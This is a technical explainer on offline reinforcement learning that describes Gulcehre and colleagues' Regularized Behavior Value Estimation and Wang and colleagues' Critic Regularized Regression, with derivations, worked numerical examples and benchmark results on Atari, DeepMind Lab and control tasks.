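# Caglar Gulcehre's offline reinforcement learning methods: Regularized Behavior Value Estimation and Critic Regularized Regression

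## Learning from logged data, and why value estimates go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns how to act from rewards. Usually it learns online, by trying actions, receiving rewards and adjusting its behavior. In offline reinforcement learning (batch reinforcement learning in older papers), the agent learns only from a fixed log of past behavior, often someone else's, and gets no new data until training is over. This is appealing because hospitals, power plants and robots produce such logs in normal operation, and an agent that experiments on a patient or a turbine can do real damage.

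The main hazard is that training produces high value estimates for actions that never appear in the log, and the agent then acts on those estimates. Two methods from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, address this. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (R-BVE; Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) waits until training has ended to choose better actions. *Critic Regularized Regression* (CRR; Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) trains the agent to copy logged actions, but only or mainly the ones that score well. Caglar Gulcehre, formerly a staff research scientist at DeepMind, is now a professor at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Gulcehre is the first author of the R-BVE paper and the ninth of eleven authors of the CRR paper, whose first author is Ziyu Wang.

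### The log and the Q-learning loss

Each entry in the log has four parts: a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. In an Atari game, the state is a few frames of the screen, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the change in score. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The policy that produced the log is called the behavior policy. It may be a mixture of many policies, and the people who train the new agent may know nothing about it.

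*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes offline learning from off-policy learning. Off-policy algorithms also learn from old data, including data from earlier versions of the agent, but each new version adds more experience to the dataset. In offline learning, the dataset never changes, and the policy acts only after training. Most of the algorithms that people first tried offline were developed for the off-policy setting.

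Many of these algorithms use a neural network, called the critic, to estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward three steps later counts for 0.729 of its size. Once the estimates are good, the agent can easily get a policy from them by choosing the action with the highest estimated Q-value in each state.

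Q-learning trains the critic towards the values of the best possible policy. Its deep-learning version, the deep Q-network (DQN), minimizes this loss over the log:

L(θ) = average of ( Q_θ(s, a) − [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q_θ′(s′, a′) ] )²

Here θ is the critic's weights, and θ′ is a slightly older copy of them, called the target network, which keeps the target from changing at every update. The target, shown in square brackets, is the logged reward plus the critic's own estimate of the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Training an estimator towards a target that contains its own output is called bootstrapping, and it lets information about a distant reward travel backwards through the log one step at a time.

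The log supplies s, a, r and the next state s′, but the maximum over a′ includes every action available in s′, whether or not the log contains it.

### How one bad estimate spreads

Suppose the log contains one action in some next state, and the critic correctly values it at 5. A second action, absent from the log, is really worth 3, but the critic values it at 9. No training data corrected that estimate, which the network generalized from other states and actions. With a reward of 1 for reaching the next state and a discount factor of 0.9, the target should be 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Because the target uses the highest estimate, it is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead. One step further back, with no reward in between, the target is 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 when it should be 4.95, so the error spreads even to states that the log covers well.

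An online agent would soon correct this, because the inflated estimate would lead it to try the second action, collect 3, and lower the estimate from 9. Offline, the log has no data to correct the 9, so it remains and may even rise. Neural networks are smooth, as Gulcehre and colleagues point out, so raising the estimates around an unseen action tends to raise that action's estimate too, which raises the targets again.

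Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, had diagnosed the problem before either DeepMind paper and named it extrapolation error. It is the critic's error on state-action pairs that the log lacks or hardly contains. They noted that the error need not be upward on average. The maximum makes it so, because an unseen action with too low an estimate never wins, while one with too high an estimate often does. They also listed three sources:

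- The log may simply lack the pair in question.
- Where outcomes are random, the log may hold too few samples of a transition to show the true odds.
- The loss weights each pair by its frequency in the log, so the critic can be least accurate in just the places that a new policy prefers.

Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as joint torques. In the most telling experiment, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same growing store of data, but only one chose the actions that generated it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behavior, but it soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. The estimates were unstable even when the agent learned from a deliberately varied log, which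 the team collected by adding a lot of random noise to the actions.

DDPG does not take an explicit maximum over actions, because it cannot list every possible torque. Instead, a second network, the actor, proposes the next action and is trained to propose actions with high estimates. The same error still occurs. Wang and colleagues explain that the actor is likely to propose actions outside the log, on which the critic has not been trained.

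Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the log, adjusts the proposals slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended the test to Atari, using logs from a single behavior policy. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the logs, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

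### A different bias with the same symptom

Q-learning was known to overestimate values well before anyone worried about fixed logs. The older cause, maximization bias, requires only noise in the estimates, so it can occur even when the agent has tried every action many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives an example in which all m actions in a state are equally good and the estimates carry random errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.6 with four actions.

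Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it uses the same estimates to choose an action and to score it. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the target network scores it, so an overestimate in one may not appear in the other. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as a partial fix even for the ordinary overestimation bias. The target network is an older copy of the same critic, so the two can share errors.

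Double DQN helps much less with extrapolation error. Both networks have learned from the same log and neither has any data on the unseen action, so the second network's score can be as wrong as the first's. Gulcehre and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimated severely offline, and took this as a sign that extrapolation is the larger source of overestimation in that setting. The text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes the maximum's preference for optimistic errors, which occurs in any setting, from the added problem in offline learning that the chosen action may lie outside the data.

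### A runaway that fits on one page

In an appendix, Gulcehre and colleagues prove that overestimation can grow without limit, using a problem small enough to work by hand.

There are four states, and the fourth ends the episode. In the first state, action a₀ goes straight to the end and earns a reward of 1. That is the only reward anywhere, so the best policy takes it. Action a₁ leads to the second state instead, and from there action a₂ leads to the third. The critic is a tiny network that receives each state as a single number: 0 for the first, 1 for the second and β for the third. In the second and third states its output is that number times one shared weight w, whatever the action. The proof works whenever w starts above zero and β is larger than 1/γ. Take γ = 0.9 and β = 2. The log holds three steps:

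| Logged step | Reward | Critic's estimate | Q-learning target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state, a₀, to the end | 1 | u₁ | 1 |
| First state, a₁, to the second state | 0 | u₂ | 0.9w |
| Second state, a₂, to the third state | 0 | w | 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w |

The last row makes the estimate diverge. Training pulls w towards 1.8w, so the target rises whenever w does. The gradient, without the constant factor of 2 that the proof also drops, is w − 1.8w = −0.8w. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update therefore increases w by 8%, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times its starting value. Its true value is zero, because no reward follows the second state.

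The error reaches the first state through the middle row. If w starts at 1 and the other two estimates at 0, u₂ approaches about half of w and is near 1,100 after 100 steps, while u₁ approaches its correct value of 1. The agent therefore gives up a guaranteed reward for a path that gives no reward, even though the log contained every step of the optimal path from the start. Momentum and adaptive optimizers such as Adam do not help because they don't change the sign of the update.

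The original example lacks a step from the third state to the end. If we add one with reward 0, the critic's estimate there is 2w and the target is 0, which contributes 2 × 2w = 4w to the gradient. The total becomes −0.8w + 4w = 3.2w, so each update subtracts 0.32w from the weight, and after ten updates about 2% of it is left.

Both versions use the same network, learning rate and loss. They differ in coverage, meaning how much of the space of states and actions the log contains, and the missing coverage causes the runaway. The maximum hardly matters here, because all actions in the third state share one estimate. If the critic generalizes, bootstrapping from a state where the log contains no action is enough to make the estimates run away. A lookup table with a separate entry for each state would not have this problem, because the entry for the third state would stay at its initial value.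 The example proves that divergence is possible but doesn't show how often it happens, as the authors also acknowledge.

### Where real critics go wrong

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) traces much of the error in larger networks to how networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component, behave outside the data. Their output soon continues in a straight line, so if the estimated value is rising at the edge of the logged actions, it keeps rising beyond them. On four datasets from simulated robot tasks, the logged actions had on average 62% to 84% of the largest possible magnitude, while the actions with the highest estimates had 95% to 99%. Layer normalization, a common way to stabilize such networks, barely changed this gap.

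The critics in that test were trained only on logged state-action pairs, with no maximum in the target. So removing the maximum from training does not make it safe to maximize over the critic afterwards. This matters for R-BVE, which maximizes over its critic to choose actions after training.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. One way of following the critic's gradient toward higher values produced the highest estimates in the comparison, but its actions were the furthest from the logged ones and performed poorly. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still treats extrapolation error on unseen actions as the field's central challenge.

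### A common set of logs

*RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides shared data and shared rules for comparing remedies. The benchmark covers Atari games, simulated control and locomotion tasks, and a suite that imitates real-world complications such as delays. Each entry records the next action as well as the usual four parts. For Atari, the team logged five complete training runs of an online DQN agent per game, with 50 million transitions in each run, so the data ranges from poor early play to the agent's best. Researchers may tune their methods on nine of the 46 games by running candidate policies in them and keeping the settings that score best. The other 37 are held back, and the benchmark's own baselines use the settings from the nine without further tuning. This imitates the position of someone who cannot try out twenty policies on a real power plant. The logs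 are unusually varied, however, which affects what a good score means. On the held-back games, ordinary off-policy algorithms were competitive and some beat BCQ, the opposite of the 2019 result on logs from a single policy.

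## Training with Regularized Behavior Value Estimation

R-BVE trains a critic with a two-part loss. One part fits the critic to the behavior policy's values, and the other, a ranking penalty, holds down the estimates of actions missing from the logged data. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

### Fitting the critic to the behavior policy

The first part of the loss comes from SARSA, an older online algorithm named after the five items it uses: state, action, reward, next state, and next action.

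L(θ) = average of ( Q_θ(s, a) − [ r + γ · Q_θ′(s′, a′) ] )²

This loss differs from the Q-learning loss only in its target, which uses the value of a′, the next action in the log, instead of the maximum value over all actions. In the earlier example with the unseen action overvalued at 9, the target is now the correct 5.5, because the 9 never enters the calculation. The divergence in the runaway example cannot start either, because the log contains no action in the third state, so the loss has no target for the row that diverged.

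Online, SARSA improves the policy because the agent keeps acting on its latest estimates and learning from the results. A fixed log removes that feedback, so the SARSA loss only evaluates the behavior policy. Gulcehre and colleagues call this behavior value estimation (BVE). It needs no model of the behavior policy, and the log can contain play from many policies. But the estimates include the behavior policy's later mistakes, so an action that leads to a large reward will get a low estimate if the logged players usually failed to collect that reward.

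Because the log contains whole episodes, the critic could instead learn without bootstrapping, directly from the rewards that followed each action. *Addressing Extrapolation Error in Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the 2020 workshop version of the paper, reports a test of this method on the nine Atari tuning games. The method reached a median score of 53.7, compared with 88.2 for BVE. Noise is a likely reason for the lower score, because an observed return depends on every random event up to the end of the episode.

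### The ranking penalty

At deployment, the agent chooses an action by comparing the estimated values of all available actions, including unseen ones whose estimates BVE never trains. Errors in those estimates no longer spread through the training targets, but they can still affect which action the agent chooses.

The ranking penalty therefore asks the critic to rate each logged action above the alternatives by at least a margin ν. For a logged action a in state s, it is:

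C(θ) = w(s) · sum over the other actions b of max( Q_θ(s, b) − Q_θ(s, a) + ν, 0 )²

w(s) = exp( ( G(s) − average G ) / 0.5 )

G(s) is the discounted sum of rewards from s onwards in the logged episode. The average is over the current minibatch, the small sample of the log used for one update. Training minimizes the SARSA loss plus a coefficient λ times this penalty.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the critic values the logged action at 1.00:

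| Other action | Estimate | Estimate − 1.00 + 0.05 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.0629 |

Action B adds a little to the penalty even though it ranks below the logged action, because the gap is smaller than the margin, while action C adds nothing. If the episode's return was 0.5 above average, the weight is e¹, or about 2.72, and the penalty becomes 0.171. If the return was 0.5 below average, the weight is about 0.37 and the penalty is 0.023.

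Minimizing the penalty lowers the value estimates for A and B and raises the estimate for the logged action. The SARSA loss moves the logged action's estimate back towards its target, but it doesn't do the same for A or B unless the log contains them in similar states. The penalty's lasting effect is therefore mostly to lower the estimates of unseen actions.

The weight matters because the sum covers all the other actions, whether or not they appear elsewhere in the log. Suppose one state appears ten times in the log. Nine times the player takes action X and finishes 0.5 below the average return, and once the player takes Y and finishes 0.5 above it. Without weights, nine entries push X above Y and one pushes Y above X, so the critic learns to rank X higher merely because it is common. With weights, the nine entries count for 9 × 0.37 = 3.3 and the single entry for 2.7. These totals are nearly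 even, so the SARSA loss has more influence on which action ranks higher. If the returns were 1.0 below and above average instead, Y's single entry would outweigh X's nine by about six to one.

The idea for the weight came from CRR's filter. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no filter and one based on the advantage, and found that this weight worked best with discrete actions. It is based on how a return compares with the minibatch's average return, not with what is normal in that state, so a poor action in a very favorable state can still get a large weight.

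Because the weight favors actions from successful episodes, some policy improvement happens during training, as the paper acknowledges, but the greedy choice at deployment is the only explicit improvement step.

### How it differs from Conservative Q-Learning

The closest relative of the ranking penalty is the one in Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a year earlier. In the version that Gulcehre and colleagues used for comparison, the penalty on a logged action is:

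α · [ log( sum over all actions b of exp Q(s, b) ) − Q(s, a) ]

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth substitute for the maximum. With the four estimates above it is 2.33, so the penalty before multiplying by α is 2.33 − 1.00 = 1.33. The penalty never reaches zero, and its logarithm term pushes down every action's estimate in proportion to exp Q. Action C, which the ranking penalty does not affect, receives about 16% of this downward push. CQL also treats logged actions from good and bad episodes alike.

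The larger difference is in the rest of the loss. CQL adds its penalty to an algorithm that improves the policy throughout training, and its Atari version keeps the maximum in the target. CQL also has a guarantee that R-BVE lacks. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly, the critic's average value for the policy does not exceed the true one. They also prove that the penalty widens the gap in value between logged actions and the rest. For R-BVE, the evidence of these effects is experimental. On the nine tuning games, a larger coefficient widened the gaps between action values and reduced the average overestimation.

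### Is one improvement step enough?

Choosing the best action under the behavior policy's values is one round of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Policy iteration often needs only a few rounds, which is why Gulcehre and colleagues thought that a single one might do. They prove that it is enough under these conditions:

- Each action has a fixed outcome, and every episode ends.
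- There is no discounting, and the only reward comes at the end, where it is either low or high.
- From any state where the high reward is still possible, the behavior policy has some chance of reaching it.
- The critic's values for the behavior policy are exact.

The proof starts from the fact that an action's value is above the low reward only if the behavior policy sometimes reaches the high reward after taking it. The greedy agent therefore always picks an action that keeps the high reward possible. The same is true in every state that follows, so the episode must end with the high reward. The greedy policy reaches the high reward every time, even if the behavior policy reaches it only once in a thousand attempts.

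The result can fail when there are three possible rewards. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 6, and another leads to a state where the behavior policy picks evenly between rewards of 10 and 0. The second action has a value of 5 under the behavior policy, so the greedy agent takes the 6, even though it would choose the 10 if it reached the other state. R-BVE misses this because it does not do a second round of evaluation.

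Stopping after one policy improvement step can sacrifice little value. Gulcehre and colleagues built a grid world in which one step does not quite reach the best possible policy. From the starting square, a random policy has a value of −9.518, the policy after one improvement step has a value of 42.160, and the best possible policy has a value of 42.359, so one step closes 99.6% of the gap. This is a single constructed example with exact values, and they say that one step cannot guarantee optimal behavior in general.

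Later work suggests the example is not a fluke. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments, including shortened versions of 67 Atari games. In 104 of them, acting greedily on the values of a random policy was optimal. The Atari logs in RL Unplugged come from games with "sticky" actions, which add randomness by sometimes repeating the previous move. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) tested environments with sticky actions and found that one greedy step gave at least 95% of the optimal return in more than half of them. Both results use exact values, so they support taking a single greedy step but do not show that a network trained on a log can rank unseen actions correctly. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues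 (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, also got good results from a single step, but they constrained it to stay near the logged behavior.

### Settings

| Setting | Value | How the team chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty coefficient λ | 0.005 | Tuned on nine Atari games, then kept for all other tasks |
| Margin ν | 0.05 | Not tuned on Atari or bsuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks; chosen from 0.05 and 0.5 on DeepMind Lab |
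| Divisor in the weight | 0.5 | Taken from CRR |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 on Atari | Tuned on the nine Atari games; retuned for each DeepMind Lab level |

The coefficient of 0.005 was the smallest of the five values tried, so an even smaller one might work better. The workshop version lists the same five values but reports 0.05 as the best. For a new problem, 0.005 is therefore only a starting point.

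The Atari settings also worked on 37 games that the team had not used for tuning, which is good evidence that they are robust within Atari. The DeepMind Lab results are weaker evidence because the team tested candidate settings in the environment itself and reported the best, which people with only logged data cannot do. The team suggests tuning in a simulator first, where one exists.

### Results on Atari

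The main test used the 37 held-back games of RL Unplugged. Gulcehre and colleagues normalize the scores there by the best of the policies that generated each log, so a score above 100 means that the agent outperformed its data. The 2021 paper reports these medians:

| Method | Median normalized score |
|---|---|
| R-BVE | 109.1 |
| R-DQN (Q-learning with the ranking penalty) | 108.2 |
| IQN (learns a distribution of returns) | 104.8 |
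| REM (mixes many value estimates at random) | 104.7 |
| BCQ | 102.6 |
| CQL | 98.9 |
| Double DQN | 83.1 |
| Behavior cloning | 50.8 |

R-BVE came first among the methods of its time, but its lead over R-DQN is less than one point and the scores have no error bars, so the ranking is only weak evidence that R-BVE is better than R-DQN.

On the nine tuning games, the ranking penalty improved scores more than BVE did. The workshop version reports 90.8 for Double DQN and 88.2 for BVE, so removing the maximum did not help by itself when the log was large. Adding the penalty raised BVE to 105.2, and Q-learning with the same penalty reached 108.9. The penalty also brought the largest improvement in the 2021 paper, although there R-BVE beats R-DQN on these nine games. BVE itself helps mainly when data is scarce.

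The workshop version had a third component, which limited the critic's raw output to between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by a separately learned scale. Training penalized this scale when the estimates exceeded the logged returns. The method in the 2021 paper omits this component, but the paper's R-DQN score of 108.2 is identical to the workshop score for Q-learning with both the ranking penalty and the bounded critic. The 2021 appendix also mentions the rescaling among the team's own models, so the reported R-DQN score may include it.

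### Results on DeepMind Lab

DeepMind Lab is a set of three-dimensional tasks in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. Even a log of 300 million steps covers a small part of what can happen there. The team recorded the training of R2D2, an online Q-learning agent with a memory, and then trained each method on the logs. These are the average returns, with standard errors for the last three methods:

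| Level | Cloning | Offline R2D2 | CQL | BVE | R-BVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rewards, many | 1.8 | 19.8 | 23.8 ± 5.1 | 23.7 ± 3.8 | 31.4 ± 1.7 |
| Object rewards, few | 2.9 | 8.5 | 9.3 ± 2.5 | 7.6 ± 2.1 | 13.4 ± 2.6 |
| Watermaze | 0.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 ± 3.7 | 9.9 ± 2.7 | 14.1 ± 4.2 |
| Select the non-matching object | 1.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 ± 2.4 | 9.4 ± 2.3 | 9.6 ± 3.2 |

R-BVE has the highest average on all four levels. Plain BVE does not have a higher average than the remaining offline methods on every level, although the paper's text says it does. Its average is below those of both CQL and offline R2D2 on the level with few object rewards, and equal to CQL's on the level with many.

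The contributions of BVE and the ranking penalty vary by task. On the two object-reward levels, BVE alone does about as well as offline R2D2 or CQL, and the gain comes from the ranking penalty. On the non-matching task, nearly all of the gain comes from BVE, and the penalty adds only 0.2. Both help on the watermaze. The standard errors are large, so this pattern is at most suggestive.

R-BVE's scores are also far below those of the online agent that produced the logs. The online agent's best average return during training was 64.5 on the level with many object rewards, about twice R-BVE's score, and on each of the other three levels it was more than three times R-BVE's score. On Atari, by contrast, R-BVE typically outperformed its data.

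### Continuous actions

R-BVE as published works only with discrete actions, such as joystick moves. Its ranking penalty and greedy choice both evaluate every available action, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as joint torques. Gulcehre and his coauthors left extending it to such actions for future work.

*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* tested an adaptation of Regularized Behavior Value Estimation on 32 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark made up largely of simulated robot tasks. The adaptation sampled many actions to approximate the maximum, and it drew the next action from a cloned behavior policy because the data did not include it. On a scale where 100 matches an expert, it averaged about 3 points per task with the published weights and 23 with a fixed weight chosen for each task. The paper's own method averaged 44.

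This was a rival team's adaptation, and drawing the next action from a model gives up part of what makes BVE safe, but the jump from 3 to 23 suggests that the weight is a weakness. A likely cause is the scale of the rewards. With a divisor of 0.5, a return 5 above average multiplies the penalty by about 22,000, and returns on some of these tasks reach the thousands. The size of the returns is therefore worth checking before using R-BVE with that divisor on a new problem, even one with discrete actions.

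## Training with Critic Regularized Regression

CRR trains a critic and a policy together. The policy learns by behavior cloning, copying logged actions, with each action weighted according to the critic's estimates. CRR improves its policy throughout training, whereas R-BVE takes its one explicit improvement step afterward. CRR also works with continuous actions, because it never has to compare every available action.

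### The training loop

Wang and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Draw a minibatch from the log.
2. Update the critic. For each entry, sample actions in the next state s′ from the current policy, and move Q(s, a) towards r + γ · (the average estimate for those sampled actions).
3. Update the policy. For each entry, make the logged action a more probable in state s, in proportion to a weight f(s, a).
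4. Every 100 updates, copy both networks into the target networks, which supply the sampled actions and their estimates in step 2.

The paper's own listing puts step 3 before step 2, which matters little in a loop. The policy's loss is:

L(φ) = − average of f(s, a) · log π_φ(a | s)

Here φ denotes the policy network's weights, and π_φ(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s. If f is always 1, this is behavior cloning.

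CRR's critic target lies between those of Q-learning and BVE. For the next state, Q-learning uses the highest value estimate, BVE uses the estimate for the logged action, and CRR uses the estimate for the action its current policy would choose. CRR's critic therefore estimates the value of the current policy, and its targets rise as that policy improves.

### Three ways to weight a logged action

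The weight depends on the action's advantage, its value compared with what the policy would get on average in that state. With continuous actions nobody can calculate that average exactly, so CRR estimates it from four actions a₁ to a₄ sampled from the policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − [ Q(s, a₁) + Q(s, a₂) + Q(s, a₃) + Q(s, a₄) ] / 4

There are three variants:

- **Binary** copies the action if A is above zero and ignores it otherwise.
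- **Binary max** does the same, but subtracts the highest of the four estimates instead of their average.
- **Exponential** copies every action with weight exp(A/β), up to a cap of 20. The team set β to 1.

Suppose the four sampled actions have estimates of 4.0, 5.0, 5.5 and 6.5. Their average is 5.25 and their maximum is 6.5.

| Estimate for the logged action | A | Binary | Binary max | Exponential, β = 1 |
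|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 6.0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 4.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

With only four samples, all of them may happen to be poor, which makes a mediocre logged action look good by comparison. Binary max makes this mistake rarer by subtracting the maximum of the sampled actions' values.

Wang and colleagues tried several values of β on a few tasks and saw little effect. The reward scale is still worth checking, as it is with R-BVE, because at β = 1 the exponential weight reaches its cap of 20 at an advantage of about 3, and the critic in these experiments covers returns from 0 to 100.

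### Where the exponential weight comes from

The exponential weight solves an optimization problem. In each state, we look for the action probabilities q that maximize

(average of Q(s, a) under q) − β · KL(q, μ)

where μ is the behavior policy. The KL divergence, which is the sum over actions of q(a|s) · log( q(a|s) / μ(a|s) ), measures how far q has moved from μ. It is zero when the two are equal and infinite if q ever picks an action that μ never takes. The CRR paper prints a plus sign before β, but that would reward the policy for leaving the log, and the solution it then gives belongs to the minus sign.

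Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with a constant c(s) that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, gives

Q(s, a) − β · [ log q(a|s) − log μ(a|s) + 1 ] − c(s) = 0

and solving for q gives

q(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

Z(s) = sum over all actions b of μ(b|s) · exp( Q(s, b)/β )

The best policy is therefore the behavior policy reweighted to favor actions with high estimated values. This reweighting is strong when β is small and fades as β grows, until only plain behavior cloning remains.

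Computing the normalizing constant Z(s) requires the behavior policy's probability for every action in the state, but the log contains only samples from that policy, often a single action per state. Wang and colleagues therefore omit Z(s) and instead subtract the state's average value inside the exponential, which turns exp(Q/β) into exp(A/β). The resulting error is the same for all actions in a state, so it changes how much that state counts in the loss but not the relative weights of its actions.

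The last step is to train the policy network to match q. Since q is μ times a weight and the logged actions already come from μ, CRR can clone those actions with that weight, without a model of the behavior policy.

In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) derived the same update at the same time, using a limit on the divergence instead of a penalty. Each team describes the other's policy update as equivalent to its own. AWAC is for agents that learn first from logged data and then online. In that setting, a separate model of the behavior policy becomes a problem because it fits worse as new data arrives.

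### A bandit with a lucky arm

Older methods of this kind, such as advantage-weighted regression (AWR), compute the advantage from the rewards that followed an action in the log. CRR relies on a critic instead, and Wang and colleagues use a small example to show why.

There is one state with two actions, or arms. Arm one gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5. Arm two always gives 0.9. Arm one accounts for two thirds of the logged actions.

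| How the method weights logged actions | Resulting share of arm one |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 67% |
| Observed payoff, exponential, β = 1 | 60% |
| Observed payoff, copied only if above average | 50% |
| Critic's estimate, exponential, β = 1 | 57% |
| Critic's estimate, binary | 0% |

With observed payoffs, arm one's average weight is (e¹ + e⁰)/2 = 1.86 and arm two's is e⁰·⁹ = 2.46. Multiplied by each arm's share of the log, these become 1.24 and 0.82, so arm one still has the larger total weight. The yes-or-no version keeps only samples with payoffs above the log's average of 0.63. These are all of arm two's samples and the half of arm one's with a payoff of 1, and each group makes up a third of the log.

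A correct critic assigns arm one a value of 0.5, which is below the average, so the binary filter always excludes it. The exponential variant performs much worse. With β = 1, arm one's weight is e⁰·⁵ = 1.65. Multiplying each arm's weight by its share of the log gives 1.10 for arm one and 0.82 for arm two, so arm one remains more likely under the policy. More training doesn't help, because every round reweights the same log. Arm two becomes more likely only when β is below 0.4/log 2, or about 0.58.

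The paper does not give these exponential percentages, which come from applying the formulas to its example. They make the case for the critic look weaker at β = 1, where the choice of estimate changes arm one's share by only three points, but the difference is larger at lower β. At β = 0.1, the critic-based weight cuts arm one's share to about 4%, while the payoff-based weight raises it to 73%, because arm one's payoff of 1, when it occurs, is higher than the other arm's guaranteed 0.9.

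A similar problem occurred on larger tasks, where scores fell when the team computed advantages from five steps of logged rewards. The team attributes this to the age of the data, since rewards collected by an old policy do not show what the current policy would earn.

### What holds for a table and fails for a network

Wang and colleagues prove several results for a version of CRR that uses lookup tables and exact values calculated from the transition counts in the log.

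The policy never takes an action that the log lacks in that state, because the formula for q gives any action with μ = 0 a q of 0, whatever its estimate.

Each round also leaves the policy at least as good as before in every state. The binary filter keeps only actions whose value is at least the current policy's average, so the new policy's average can't be lower. The same argument applies at each later step of the episode. For the exponential variant, the proof fixes a limit on the divergence, which amounts to a different β in each state, so it does not cover the single β of 1 used in the experiments. As the log grows, the values calculated from it approach the true values for the actions it contains.

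Repeated rounds solve the problem that defeated R-BVE's single step, the choice between a certain 6 and a state where the behavior policy picks evenly between 10 and 0. Suppose the log contains both choices equally often. These are the rounds of the binary filter:

| Round | Value of the 6 | Value of moving on | Average | Actions kept in the first state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | Take the 6 |
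| 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | Both |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 | Move on |

In round 1 the filter also drops the 0 in the second state, so moving on becomes worth 10. The filter runs on the whole log each time, so it can recover an action it rejected earlier.

These guarantees do not hold for neural networks. The policy network gives some probability to actions missing from the log, and CRR evaluates the critic at actions sampled from the policy when it computes both the target and the advantage. Cloning therefore reduces the extrapolation error in the target but does not remove it. In the earlier example, where the unseen action is overvalued at 9, a policy that gives this action a 10% chance produces a target of 5.86, between the correct 5.5 and Q-learning's 9.1.

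Recent evidence suggests that CRR policies do drift. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained three diffusion policies from the same starting point. Such policies generate an action by gradually removing noise. They measured how many actions fell outside a region meant to hold 95% of a cloned policy's actions. The share was 6.8% for cloning and 31.3% for CRR, and CRR's critic tended to rate the outlying actions higher. Some of this drift may be intended, since a rare but good logged action can also lie outside that region.

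### Scores

The main tests used continuous-control logs from RL Unplugged and compared CRR with methods including D4PG and advantage-weighted behavior models (ABM). D4PG is an online algorithm that uses the same kind of critic as CRR but trains its policy directly to produce actions with high estimated value. ABM first clones logged actions that did better than expected over several steps, then trains a second policy that must stay close to the first. Each score is the average of three runs, using the best snapshot from each.

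| Task | Cloning | D4PG | ABM | BCQ | CRR exponential | CRR binary | CRR binary max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 386 | 855 | 798 | 444 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Walker walk | 417 | 939 | 846 | 748 | 901 | 936 | 951 |
| Cheetah run | 407 | 308 | 304 | 368 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
| Insert ball | 385 | 154 | 409 | 98 | 625 | 654 | 636 |
| Humanoid run | 382 | 1 | 302 | 22 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
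| Humanoid corridor | 220 | 4 | 64 | not tested | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Rodent two-tap | 325 | 16 | 598 | not tested | 543 | 615 | 588 |

D4PG performs about as well as CRR on the easy tasks, where the logged data covers most situations the policy can encounter. On the humanoid tasks, which have many joints to control, D4PG scores almost zero, far below even plain behavior cloning. The two methods differ mainly in how they train the policy, so this comparison is good evidence that CRR works on the humanoid tasks because it trains its policy by cloning.

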